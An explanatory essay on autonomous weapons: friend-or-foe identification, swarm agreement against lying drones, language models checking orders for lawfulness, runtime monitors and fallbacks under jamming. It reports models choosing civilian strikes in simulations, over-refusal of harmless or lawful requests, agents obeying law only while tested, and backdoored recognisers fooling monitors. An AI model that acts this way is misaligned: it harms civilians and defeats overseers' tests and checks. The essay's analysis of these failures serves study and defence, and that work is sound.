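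On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and a drone boat rescued its pilot. Two days later, CENTCOM's preliminary investigation blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*. An American official confirmed to the Associated Press that US forces had fired on the jet (*F-16 crashed in the Mideast after ‘incorrect targeting’ by another US aircraft*, 2026). Another report, Anews' *US military probes possible friendly fire in F-16 crash* (2026), cites an official's account in *The New York Times* that a second F-16 may have locked onto the jet while it was trying to intercept an Iranian cruise missile.

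Another official said near misses of this kind are common in the strait because defenders have to fly close to the drones and missiles they are chasing, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing*. The full investigation continues. In both 2026 cases, Iranian attacks created the conditions for the mistake, but CENTCOM has not said that Iran interfered with anyone's identification equipment.

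An enemy could create those conditions on purpose, for example by sending cheap drones towards a base just as friendly aircraft are due back. An autonomous weapon doesn't panic, but its designers may have set it to require less evidence of hostility during a raid, which would make it more likely to attack the returning aircraft.

### When a member of the group lies

If the imaginary drone gets no reply from a lorry, it can ask the other drones in its swarm whether they have identified the lorry. An enemy who controls one of those drones can make it give different answers to different members of the swarm.

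Suppose drone A tells B that the lorry is friendly but tells C that it is hostile. When B and C compare what A told them, C reports "hostile". B would receive the same messages if A had told both of them "friendly" and C had misreported it. B therefore cannot tell whether A or C is compromised, so a group of three cannot tolerate even one compromised drone.

Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to reach agreement if up to *f* of them may lie. It therefore needs at least 4 members to tolerate one liar, 7 for two and 16 for five. The group reaches agreement if all the honest members settle on the same answer and, when the original sender is honest, that answer is what it sent.

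In a group of four with one traitor, A sends a message to B, C and D, who each pass it on to the other two and then take the majority of the three versions they have. If A is loyal and D lies, B has two true versions and one false one. If A is the traitor, B, C and D all compare the same three messages, so they reach the same result. More traitors require more rounds of messages.

Signatures make the problem easier. If A has to sign its reports, B and C can expose A by comparing the two contradictory versions, and C cannot forge a message from A. As long as messages arrive within a known time, the loyal members can then agree no matter how many traitors there are. This works only if each drone has its own signing key.

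Under jamming, drones cannot count on messages arriving within a time limit. A drone in a swarm of *n* has to decide after receiving *n* − *f* answers, because *f* traitors might never reply. But the missing answers may belong to loyal drones that the enemy has jammed, and *f* of the answers received may be false. Loyal answers are certain to outnumber false ones only if *n* − 2*f* > *f*, or *n* > 3*f*, so the swarm again needs at least 3*f* + 1 members, even with signatures. A swarm of ten can therefore tolerate three traitors, but it needs seven answers to decide anything, so an enemy can stop it from making decisions by jamming four drones.

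Drones that follow the protocol can also agree on something false. If all ten use the same recogniser, one coat of paint on a friendly lorry or one backdoor in the recogniser may make every drone report the lorry as a tank. The protocol's count of compromised drones assumes that the enemy has to corrupt them one at a time, but a shared weakness lets the enemy fool all of them at once.

In Park and Yoo's 2026 simulation, four drones located themselves by their distances from four reference drones. This method too depended on the reference drones reporting their true positions. A position in space has three coordinates, so the fourth distance serves as a check. If one reference drone reported a false position, the check could reveal a contradiction, but identifying which drone was responsible would generally take a fifth reference drone.

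Rejecting doubtful reports can also force the swarm to rely on old data, as it did in *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms*. If a rejected report gave a real friend's position, that friend's last accepted position gets older and the circle around it keeps growing.

### Friends that carry no IFF

Infantry and small expendable drones often carry no IFF. A transponder adds weight, drains the battery and may cost more than the drone. Any drone that comes down behind enemy lines could also give the enemy working cryptographic keys. For soldiers on foot, each transponder reply is also a radio signal that an enemy can trace.

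If no friend of a given kind can reply, *r* is zero and the formula gives a probability of *a*. Silence then adds no information, because a silent soldier is as likely to be friendly as he was before the drone sent a challenge.

Armies therefore try to keep these friendly forces away from autonomous weapons. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reports that Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, the head of the drone maker Aero Center, described a one-off test in which quadcopters flew to the front line and then searched a set area for anything to attack. He said drones with human pilots later found a couple of dead Russian soldiers there. Such quadcopters don't need to recognise friendly forces if none are in the area, but UNIAN notes that this approach takes careful planning and still risks hitting friendly troops or civilians.

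The owner has to allow for how far friendly troops could move after their positions were last checked. A soldier walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 2.5 kilometres in 30 minutes. If the drone may attack for 30 minutes after the check, the edge of its attack area should be at least that far from the nearest patrol, plus an allowance for errors in the drone's own position. Cutting the time to five minutes reduces the distance to 420 metres but leaves the drone much less time to find a target.

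The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft, routes along which air defences hold fire. These corridors protect aircraft only if the people operating the weapons also plan around them. The Tornado was flying at the published speed and height for its return, but the Ministry of Defence said it might have taken a different route if the planners had considered where the Patriot batteries were. Military Times reports that the air-defence plan had not reached every unit involved before the Gettysburg shootdown.

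A corridor also protects an enemy who flies in it. If defenders hold fire along the route their own drones take home, an enemy drone can follow one back to the base. The owner can change the routes often and challenge any aircraft that uses them, but a small friendly drone without a transponder can't reply, so the challenge won't distinguish it from an enemy drone following it.

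## Can it tell a lawful order from an unlawful one?

Suppose the imaginary drone's own commander orders it to attack a fuel lorry parked beside a clinic. The order passes both the authentication and authorisation checks, but neither shows whether the attack is lawful. That depends on whose lorry it is, how many people are in the clinic, what the explosion would do to them and how badly the enemy needs the fuel.

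The HACMS researchers assumed that an authorised user may give any command, so their design would not stop a thief with a stolen key, or a real commander, from ordering a massacre. A drone that could recognise an unlawful order would still have some protection after an enemy obtained its keys.

Language models refuse most requests that are openly unlawful. They do worse at applying the law to complicated situations, and the models small enough to run on a vehicle have done very badly. A weapon that can refuse also gives the enemy something new to exploit, because a false sign that a site is protected may be enough to stop an attack.

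### Which orders a soldier must refuse

Under customary law, soldiers must disobey a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one that is obviously unlawful. As Grimal and Pollard explain in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021), countries apply this duty differently. In the United States, a soldier may disobey only if the ordered act is clearly unlawful. German practice also requires an order to respect human dignity and to be "of use for service", so German soldiers have more grounds for refusing.

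The word "manifestly" matters because soldiers rarely know everything their commander knows. A soldier told to shoot prisoners needs no further information to refuse, but one told to shell a building usually can't tell whether there is an enemy headquarters in the basement.

Two central rules of IHL often depend on such information. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

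| Order | What would make it unlawful | What the drone would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Kill soldiers who have surrendered | It is always unlawful | Nothing more, if the order mentions the surrender |
| Attack a hospital | IHL protects hospitals unless the enemy uses them for hostile acts and ignores a warning | Who is using the building, and whether anyone gave a warning |
| Attack a lorry | The lorry is civilian | What it carries, and for whom |
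| Attack a fuel lorry beside a clinic | The expected harm to civilians is excessive | How many people are in the clinic, what the explosion would do and what the attack would achieve |

A better camera would supply some of these facts, but not the military advantage, which depends on the commander's plans. Even with every fact available, the law gives no formula for weighing a fuel lorry against civilian lives, and two competent lawyers may disagree. Schieman's *LAWS and the Law* gives three reasons why following laws is harder for a machine than it looks: the rules differ in kind, their words change meaning with context, and applying them can require reasoning about the whole situation at once.

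### The ethical governor

An early proposal for building the law into a weapon used written rules. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, designed and demonstrated a prototype runtime monitor that checks a robot's planned attacks before the weapon can fire. Its constraints come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, a force's own instructions on when it may shoot. Each constraint has a logical form, which may use deontic logic, a formal language for what is forbidden, permitted or required.

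For the imaginary drone, one constraint might be

forbidden(attack(*x*)) if distance(*x*, nearest hospital) < 200 metres.

When the drone proposes a target, the governor calculates the distance and checks whether the attack would violate the constraint. If so, it blocks the attack and notifies the planning software, which can look for another plan. In the design by Arkin and colleagues, the governor also warns the operator of a possible violation.

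Engineers can read every rule in such a system and could in principle prove that the weapon never fires when a rule forbids it, but the proof would cover only the logic, not the accuracy of the data. If false navigation signals have shifted the drone's estimated position by 600 metres, the governor may calculate that a lorry right beside a hospital is 600 metres away from it. To write a rule for proportionality, someone would also have to turn the word "excessive" into a number.

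Arkin also wanted the system to send messages to military lawyers for later review, hoping to discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks. He told the technology writer Hyman that only the US Defense Department could say whether it meant to use the design.

### Requests that are openly unlawful

A rule-based governor needs its facts in a fixed form, whereas a language model can read an order in ordinary words. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, gave eight models 322 requests that openly violated IHL. They based the requests on the 161 customary rules identified by the International Committee of the Red Cross. One request asked how to disguise fighters as civilians. Seven models refused more than 93 per cent of the requests, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused all of them. Mistral Large had the lowest refusal rate, at 88.8 per cent.

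A model could also get a perfect score on this test by refusing everything that sounds dangerous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 66 per cent of harmless requests. When Mavi and colleagues added a standard instruction setting out what the law forbids and requires, the model answered 94 per cent of them and still refused at least 98 per cent of the unlawful ones. So when requests are this simple, a model can refuse unlawful ones without refusing many harmless ones.

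Orders to a drone rarely state an unlawful aim openly. They are more likely to give just a target type and coordinates, and models were worse at refusing harmful requests that looked technical. One request was for a drone program that would find hospitals and then call a function to launch a missile. The models objected, but some still supplied part of the code.

### Scenarios based on real wars

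Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *WARBENCH*. They based 136 scenarios on conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models to plan as the commander. Experts in military law wrote checklists for judging the plans, and three language models applied them. The compliance score measures how often a model's plan respected a legal constraint when one applied.

| Model | Compliance | Scenarios refused |
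|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that refusal rates are completely unconnected to compliance. Their figures don't quite support this, since the three small models had the lowest rates of both. But among the stronger models, refusal rates are a poor guide to safety. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, and complied less often when it did answer. Refusals also depended on the subject. The three commercial models refused the scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused a scenario set in the former Soviet region, although the violence was comparable.

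The three small models matter most for a drone that cannot rely on its radio link. Li and colleagues ran them on a gaming laptop as a stand-in for military hardware. The models often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects these places. Storing each parameter with fewer bits makes a model smaller still, but it made compliance much worse. Going from 16 bits to 4 cut Llama 3.2's score from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent, and the model still took 17 seconds on average to reach a decision. All three models have only about 3 to 4 billion parameters, so larger ones like those on Scout AI's vehicles may do better.

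The large models made subtler mistakes, often about proportionality. In one scenario, rebels hold a building that shares a courtyard with a maternity hospital sheltering more than 800 people. DeepSeek's plan cited proportionality and forbade the tanks to fire at the building, in case it collapsed onto the hospital. It then ordered snipers to shoot the fuel cans on the rebels' vehicles. Li and colleagues note that some of these vehicles stood in the courtyard, so the explosions could have killed the people the plan was meant to protect.

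Models that identified the relevant law more often also complied with it more often. Reasoning before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points in the five models with a reasoning mode. The prompt for the hospital scenario included an instruction to address proportionality, which a real order might not include.

The small gaps between the top models mean little. Three models served as judges, and all three were also among the models tested. In a trial on 27 cases, they agreed with human experts on 23 to 25. The gap between large and small models is far too wide for judging errors to explain.

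### Knowing the rules and choosing targets

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the patch defence called ARMOR, tests whether models know the rules. The researchers gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions based on US texts about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1 to 95.4 per cent, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 81 and 91 per cent.

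This result is much better than the small models' result in WARBENCH, but the task was much easier. Each question named the issue and offered three answers, one of them correct. Some questions had nothing to do with the use of force, such as one about an official's duty to report the status of a senior officer's financial disclosure. The models did worse when they had to weigh competing values than when they had to pick out stated facts.

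Six of the models also refused to answer up to 1.7 per cent of the questions, although every question had a proper answer. Words such as "engage" and "hostile intent", which also appear in a commander's lawful orders, seem to have set off their safety filters.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) studied what models do when nobody orders them to break the law. In each of 90 simulations, one model played all six countries in a crisis lasting 14 turns. Each country could take three actions per turn from a list of 30. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on dual-use targets such as railway stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians.

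Gemini 2.5 struck a civilian target in 16.7 per cent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama 3.1 in 66.7 per cent. GPT-4o had refused 98.8 per cent of the unlawful requests from Mavi and colleagues, so a model that rejects an unlawful request may still choose an unlawful act when it makes its own plans. As the crisis went on, the average expected number of civilian casualties per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

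These choices were rare: GPT-4o averaged 1.5 civilian strikes in a simulation that could contain 252 actions, or about 0.6 per cent. Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strikes may have encouraged aggression, and no human players took the same test. The models are also old now. But a planner that makes hundreds of decisions in a campaign needs a very low error rate, and a test made up of single questions posed one at a time would not show how its choices change under pressure.

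### Who supplies the facts?

In these tests, the researchers supplied the facts in writing. A drone has to get them from its sensors, its orders and reports from other units, all of which an enemy can interfere with.

In WARBENCH, Li and colleagues replaced part of the information in each scenario with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. With 40 per cent replaced, the best model's score for the tactical quality of its decisions fell from 0.84 to 0.48. Removing 40 per cent of the information lowered it only to 0.74. Models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the contradiction rather than become more cautious. An enemy may therefore gain more by feeding such a model false reports than by cutting off its information. Li and colleagues did not publish compliance scores for this test, so the effect on lawfulness is unknown.

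A commander who wants to destroy a clinic can also lie and call it a headquarters in the order. A model that reads only the order will correctly conclude that the attack as described is lawful. In the cybersecurity incidents described earlier, Anthropic's Claude models similarly trusted instructions that wrongly identified their environment as a simulation. To catch a lying commander, the drone needs information that the commander doesn't control, such as an independent list of protected sites.

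*Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) argues that testing a model alone is not enough, even if a person makes the final decision. It calls for tests of the whole system, including the data, the screens, the chain of command and the time people have to decide. It cites reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to check a target during the war in Gaza. A person with that little time could make little use of a model's legal warning.

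### Refusal as a weakness

An enemy who knows what makes a drone refuse to attack can create that trigger on purpose, for example by painting a hospital marking on an ammunition store. Suppose a town has 40 ammunition stores and 10 clinics with red crosses on their roofs, and the drone never attacks a building with that marking. If the enemy paints red crosses on the roofs of 20 of the stores, the drone will not attack 30 buildings, two thirds of which are ammunition stores.

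IHL forbids this misuse of the emblem, but an enemy willing to break the law can still do it. The drone's owner remains bound by the law even then. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, an attacker who doubts whether a normally civilian building has a military use must presume that it does not. Holding fire may then be the lawful response, even though it is what the enemy wants.

Human pilots can fall for the same trick, but their reactions vary, while drones running the same software will all react the same way. An enemy who finds a sign that fools one drone can therefore use it against the whole fleet. If the drones use a language model to interpret the scene, the sign might just be a notice saying that children are sheltering inside.

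A signed list of protected sites, loaded before launch, is harder to fake than painted symbols. It also protects a hospital whose markings are hidden, as in the WARBENCH scenario, where dust covered the red crosses on the roof. But the list becomes outdated when doctors move, and an enemy who obtains a copy can store ammunition in the listed buildings.

### How many lawful orders would it refuse?

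Even without enemy interference, a checker that is usually right can be wrong in most of its refusals. Suppose a force gives 1,000 orders, of which 5 are unlawful, and a checker catches 92 per cent of the unlawful orders but wrongly refuses 8 per cent of the lawful ones. On average, it would stop 4.6 unlawful orders and about 80 lawful ones, so about one refusal in 18 would be justified.

These rates are illustrative. The 92 per cent matches the best compliance score in WARBENCH, but that score measures how lawful a model's own plans are, not how well it detects unlawful orders from others. The number of orders is realistic for a large air campaign. Shoker and Dorsey report that the United States credits AI systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in its war with Iran.

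| Unlawful orders caught | Lawful orders wrongly refused | Unlawful orders stopped, of 5 | Lawful orders stopped, of 995 | Refusals that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 8% | 4.6 | 80 | 5% |
| 92% | 0.5% | 4.6 | 5 | 48% |
| 40% | 0.1% | 2 | 1 | 67% |

The last row shows a checker that refuses only in the most obvious cases. It misses three of the five unlawful orders but seldom blocks a lawful one. The American rule for soldiers similarly limits refusal to clearly unlawful acts.

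The first checker refuses about 17 lawful orders for every unlawful one it stops, so whether it is worth using depends on the consequences of its mistakes. It may be worth using if a wrongful refusal only delays an attack on an empty depot, but it may not be if the refusal leaves a platoon under fire without support.

The same checker is more useful if it refers doubtful orders to a lawyer instead of refusing them. At five minutes each, one lawyer could review the 84 orders it flags in 7 hours, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000. Referral requires time and a working link, and a drone already on its way to the target may have neither. The owner can avoid that problem by checking orders before launch, although the facts may change during the flight.

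### Should a weapon be able to refuse?

Grimal and Pollard argue that an autonomous weapon should judge whether its orders are lawful, once machines are capable enough. They propose "robot rules of engagement", in which several independent systems each check one aspect of an order. The machine would keep reassessing the target and the proportionality of the attack. It would also look for human failings behind the order, such as revenge or self-preservation, and could refuse even a lawful order that resulted from human error. International humanitarian law requires commanders to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and Grimal and Pollard expect that this duty will eventually oblige commanders to use such machines and respect their refusals.

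Grimal and Pollard compare their proposal to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's error. The comparison also shows the danger, as they acknowledge in a footnote about the Boeing 737 Max. Airlines had to ground the fleet in 2019 after a false reading from one sensor caused the anti-stall system to push the nose down against the pilots' efforts. In a war, an enemy would try to cause such readings. The proposal also depends on machines far more capable than those in current tests, since they assume the machines will decide well enough to count, at first sight, as "conscious".

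Supporters of law-following AI reach a similar conclusion about AI agents in general. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers build agents to refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would benefit the people they work for. Agents would have legal duties but no legal rights, and would have to pass a test of their lawfulness before being deployed for high-risk uses, especially by governments. They fear the alternative, an "AI henchman" that serves its owner regardless of the law.

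Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds the legal part of this plan workable but doubts the technical part. In experiments, some models have behaved better because they recognised that they were being tested. An agent might therefore obey the law during certification and break it later. An agent that follows only the letter of the law may also find loopholes, while following its spirit takes the moral judgement that the proposal was meant to make unnecessary. For a weapon, obeying the law only while being tested resembles a backdoor triggered by the absence of supervision.

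In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, Holland Michel opposes designing weapons to refuse unlawful orders, even if the refusal works. Many people support the idea because such weapons could prevent war crimes, and Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they can't refuse an illegal order. Holland Michel replies that preventing people from breaking the law is different from enabling them to follow it. If the weapon blocks every unlawful order, the commander no longer complies by choice, and Holland Michel calls the result "some third thing" that is neither compliance nor a violation.

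This is a serious point about responsibility, but it matters less to the people in the clinic, who survive either way. Holland Michel accepts that the practical consequences might be the same. Soldiers who refuse an order also block their commander, and few people would think this makes the commander's other decisions less free.

A more practical version of the argument is that commanders may take less care if they expect the weapon to catch their mistakes. In the first example above, 5 unlawful orders would lead to 5 unlawful attacks without the checker. Because the checker lets through only 8 per cent of unlawful orders, commanders would have to give more than 62, over 12 times as many, to cancel its benefit. A much weaker checker's benefit would be easier to cancel. If it scored 31 per cent, as Llama 3.2 did, an increase from 5 unlawful orders to 8 would be enough.

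In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) discuss lawful attacks. IHL permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but does not oblige them to. A soldier may lawfully shoot a sleeping enemy, or choose not to. A weapon programmed to follow the law perfectly would shoot every time, unless it had other instructions. Shany and Shereshevsky accept for the sake of argument that such weapons could follow the law better than people do, but they still object to using them without meaningful human control, because war would lose the mercy that people sometimes show when the law doesn't demand it.

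No legal checker can resolve this objection, because the order to shoot a sleeping soldier would pass the check. An owner could give the weapon stricter rules than the law requires, such as sparing anyone who is asleep. That would save some lives, but headquarters would have made the choice in advance, and nobody on the spot could extend it to a case the rules didn't cover. But soldiers who are free to show mercy are also free to commit crimes. The value of that freedom depends partly on how often they do each, and Shany and Shereshevsky don't base their argument on any such count.

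### Who sets the limits?

Armed forces have a strong reason to want weapons that never refuse an order. Soldiers' lives may depend on an attack, and commanders already have lawyers to advise them on whether it is lawful. In 2026 this concern reached American courts in a dispute over Anthropic's model Claude.

The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Anthropic objected to two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to designate the company a supply chain risk. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that Hegseth then quickly signed a deal with OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use".

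Two courts reached different results under different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges noted Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one government agency and found it reasonable to fear that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals the court cited and has challenged the ruling. The department has stopped using Anthropic's products.

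The appeals court also held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). On this reasoning, a refusal that protects civilians poses the same problem for a buyer as one that endangers soldiers, because the supplier has influenced what the weapon will do in both cases.

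The phrase "all lawful uses" doesn't settle who decides what is lawful. If the armed forces decide, the model adds no independent check. If the supplier decides, an unelected private company that doesn't know the classified facts can limit how a government fights a war. Shoker and Dorsey think the dispute is too narrow. They say companies' red lines cover extreme cases while the same companies help build systems that select targets today. They want states to prove before deployment that these systems can operate within the law, which would require more than the usual legal review of a new weapon.

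A supplier's limits also last only while the supplier controls the model, since anyone who holds the model's weights can remove its refusals. An owner who wants a weapon to keep refusing unlawful orders must therefore protect the refusals in the same way as the target list, with signed files and separate keys. These measures protect the refusals from thieves and junior commanders, but the owner can still remove them.

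## What should the weapon do when it suspects interference?

Suppose the imaginary drone is halfway to its search area when it loses its command link and its satellite position starts to diverge from its inertial estimate. An enemy may be jamming and spoofing it, or a hill may be blocking the radio while a cheap sensor drifts. The drone has to respond before anyone can find out which, and the enemy may have caused the alarm to provoke that response.

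A small, separate program can keep the drone within a few fixed limits even if its learned components are faulty or corrupt. It is much less useful for limits that depend on a sensor the enemy has spoofed. Every fallback behaviour also gives the enemy some advantage, so the owner has to choose which loss to accept.

### A simple program that can overrule a complicated one

Engineers call the usual design Simplex. As *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains, a primary controller normally runs the vehicle, and it may be a neural network that nobody can fully verify. A runtime monitor switches control to a simple backup controller when the vehicle is about to breach a safety limit. Some fighter jets use such a system to roll the aircraft level and pull up when it is about to hit the ground.

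In this design, engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the backup instead of the neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) relaxes this requirement for the backup by checking its commands during operation, so the backup can be a neural network too. The monitor needs protection from the software it supervises, and the isolation tested in HACMS could provide it.

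The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Let *x* be the drone's state, including its position and speed, and let *h*(*x*) be its distance inside a boundary, which becomes negative once the drone crosses it. The monitor predicts the path that the backup manoeuvre would take from *x*, and finds the smallest distance along it:

*m*(*x*) = min *h*(*x*b(θ)), over all times θ from 0 to *T*.

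Here *x*b(θ) is the predicted state θ seconds into the manoeuvre. The manoeuvre must end within *T* seconds with the drone doing something it can safely continue, such as circling. The monitor allows a command only if *m* will still be at least zero afterwards.

If the backup manoeuvre is a level turn at speed *v* and bank angle φ, its radius is *v*²/(*g* tan φ), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 20 metres per second and 45 degrees, this is about 41 metres. A drone flying straight at the boundary must start turning at least that far before it, plus the distance it covers while banking.

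### A test on a fighter jet

In September 2024, engineers and the US Air Force Test Pilot School tested a monitor called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* that Guardrails completed all 14 test points over five flights. A human pilot stood in for the learned controller and tried to break limits on altitude, area and g-force.

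Guardrails blends the two sets of commands instead of switching abruptly:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−β*m*).

A negative margin *m* counts as zero, and β determines how early the backup takes control. With an illustrative β of 0.01 per metre, the backup has less than 1 per cent of the control at a margin of 500 metres, 37 per cent at 100 metres and all of it at zero.

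In the altitude test, the jet stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through both limits. In the area tests, Guardrails turned it away from the boundary, even when the pilot steered hard towards it. The g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the real controls behaved in more complex ways than those in Guardrails' model, which also left out wind. The mathematical guarantee applies only to the model, so an owner needs a safety margin to cover the differences between the model and the real jet.

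Guardrails should also contain a faulty or backdoored policy, since it limits bad commands whatever their source. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had already applied a similar monitor to a neural network flying a simulated X-62. But the pilot in the 2024 flights tried to breach the limits only through the controls. Nobody falsified the position data that Guardrails used to calculate the jet's distance from the boundary.

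### Which limits survive a deception?

A monitor can enforce a rule only as well as it can measure whether the drone is obeying it.

| Rule | What the monitor relies on | How an enemy could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| No attack outside the search area | The drone's position | Falsify the navigation signals |
| No attack after a set time | A clock | Falsify the time, if the clock follows satellite signals |
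| No more than a set number of shots | A counter in the firing circuit | Tamper with the hardware before launch |
| No attack without fresh confirmation | A signed message and a clock | Steal the key or deceive the person confirming |
| No attack on anything except a tank | The recogniser's report | Deceive the camera or corrupt the recogniser |
| No attack near friendly forces | IFF replies and position reports | Jam them, or falsify a friend's position |

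The limits on time and shots are the strongest because they need no information from outside the drone. A cheap quartz clock with an error of 50 parts per million drifts by less than a fifth of a second in an hour, which is accurate enough to enforce the time limit.

A time limit also restricts the area a little. If the drone's top airspeed is 20 metres per second and its warhead becomes safe after ten minutes, it can't attack anything more than 12 kilometres from its launch point in still air. A tailwind of 10 metres per second raises this to 18 kilometres. False navigation signals can't extend that distance, but they can still send the drone to the wrong place within it.

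The owner has to allow for navigation errors when setting the exact search area. With the averaging test described earlier, an enemy could shift the drone's position by about 73 metres without detection, so the drone would have to start its turn 114 metres before the boundary instead of 41. Allowing for an error of 600 metres would take up most of a small search area.

A limit on shots matters for vehicles that carry several weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2016) measures a weapon's danger partly by how much damage it could do before someone corrects it. If a faulty vehicle carries eight missiles and fires one every ten seconds, it will fire about six before an operator who takes a minute can stop it. A limit of two shots between confirmations would prevent about four of those launches.

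The owner also has to decide what the drone should do when it receives no signal. If it attacks unless ordered to stop, jamming can prevent the owner from calling off the attack. If it needs a signed permission that expires after 60 seconds, jamming makes it hold fire within 60 seconds. Until the permission expires, the drone could still attack after its owner changed their mind, and it could fly up to 1.2 kilometres in that time.

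### Every fallback has a price

Scharre distinguishes three rules for a weapon that loses its link. A "fail-safe" weapon attacks only targets that a person has already approved. A "fail-dangerous" weapon may also use limited force to defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" weapon may choose new targets. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons required the fail-safe rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles.

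These rules cover what the weapon may shoot at. The owner also has to decide where it should go.

| Fallback | When it may suit the owner | What an enemy gains by triggering it |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The flight is short and a person has approved the target | The owner can't call off a mistaken strike |
| Loiter | The interruption will probably be brief | A predictable target, whose battery is running down |
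| Return | The drone still knows its position | The mission ends, and the drone may reveal its base or follow false signals elsewhere |
| Land | It is over friendly ground | Over enemy ground, an intact drone with its keys and model |
| Disarm but keep flying | Its target or position is in doubt | Protection from attack for as long as the interference lasts |
| Self-destruct | It is about to fall into enemy hands | A destroyed drone, and perhaps damage to whatever is below |

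Flying home is a poor response to suspected spoofing unless the drone can navigate another way, because false coordinates can lead it to the wrong place. According to Iran's disputed account, this is how Iranian forces captured an RQ-170 drone.

Civilian engineers often design machines to stop in untested conditions. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Software-Defined Defence* that this is often the wrong choice in war, because inaction can make the mission fail. If the imaginary drone disarmed whenever it lost its link, the enemy could defend an entire tank column with a jammer.

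The drone can, however, disarm its warhead immediately without giving up the whole mission at once, then choose a flight path based on which inputs still seem reliable. If only the link to the operator has failed, it can return by satellite navigation. If only satellite navigation is suspect, it can request instructions from the operator. If both are suspect, it can use its inertial sensors to fly a preset heading away from friendly troops. Disarming is reversible, so a false alarm does less harm than it would if the drone landed or blew itself up.

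The software also needs a way to return to normal. In the traditional Simplex design, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). With that rule, one second of convincing interference could end a two-hour mission. The paper's version can hand control back to the neural network. A weapon could sensibly require a new signed permission and agreement between two navigation sources before doing this, since a few seconds without interference may mean only that the enemy has switched off the jammer to lure the drone on.

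### Self-destruct commands

Test ranges use flight termination systems to end a flight that has gone wrong. Each has its own receiver and power supply, so it still works if the main computer fails. On command, it may cut the engine, force the vehicle into a dive or set off an explosive charge. Older American systems respond to combinations of audio tones, which an enemy could record and imitate, while newer ones use encrypted digital messages. Operators usually send one command to arm the system and another to fire it, which makes accidental firing less likely.

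An owner could secure a drone's self-destruct command with a one-time code. Before launch, the owner chooses a long random number *s* and stores only its hash, H(*s*), in the drone. To destroy the drone, the owner transmits *s*, and the drone self-destructs if the hash of the number it receives matches H(*s*). An enemy who opens a captured drone finds H(*s*) but can't feasibly work out *s*. Each drone needs a different code, because transmitting *s* reveals it to anyone listening.

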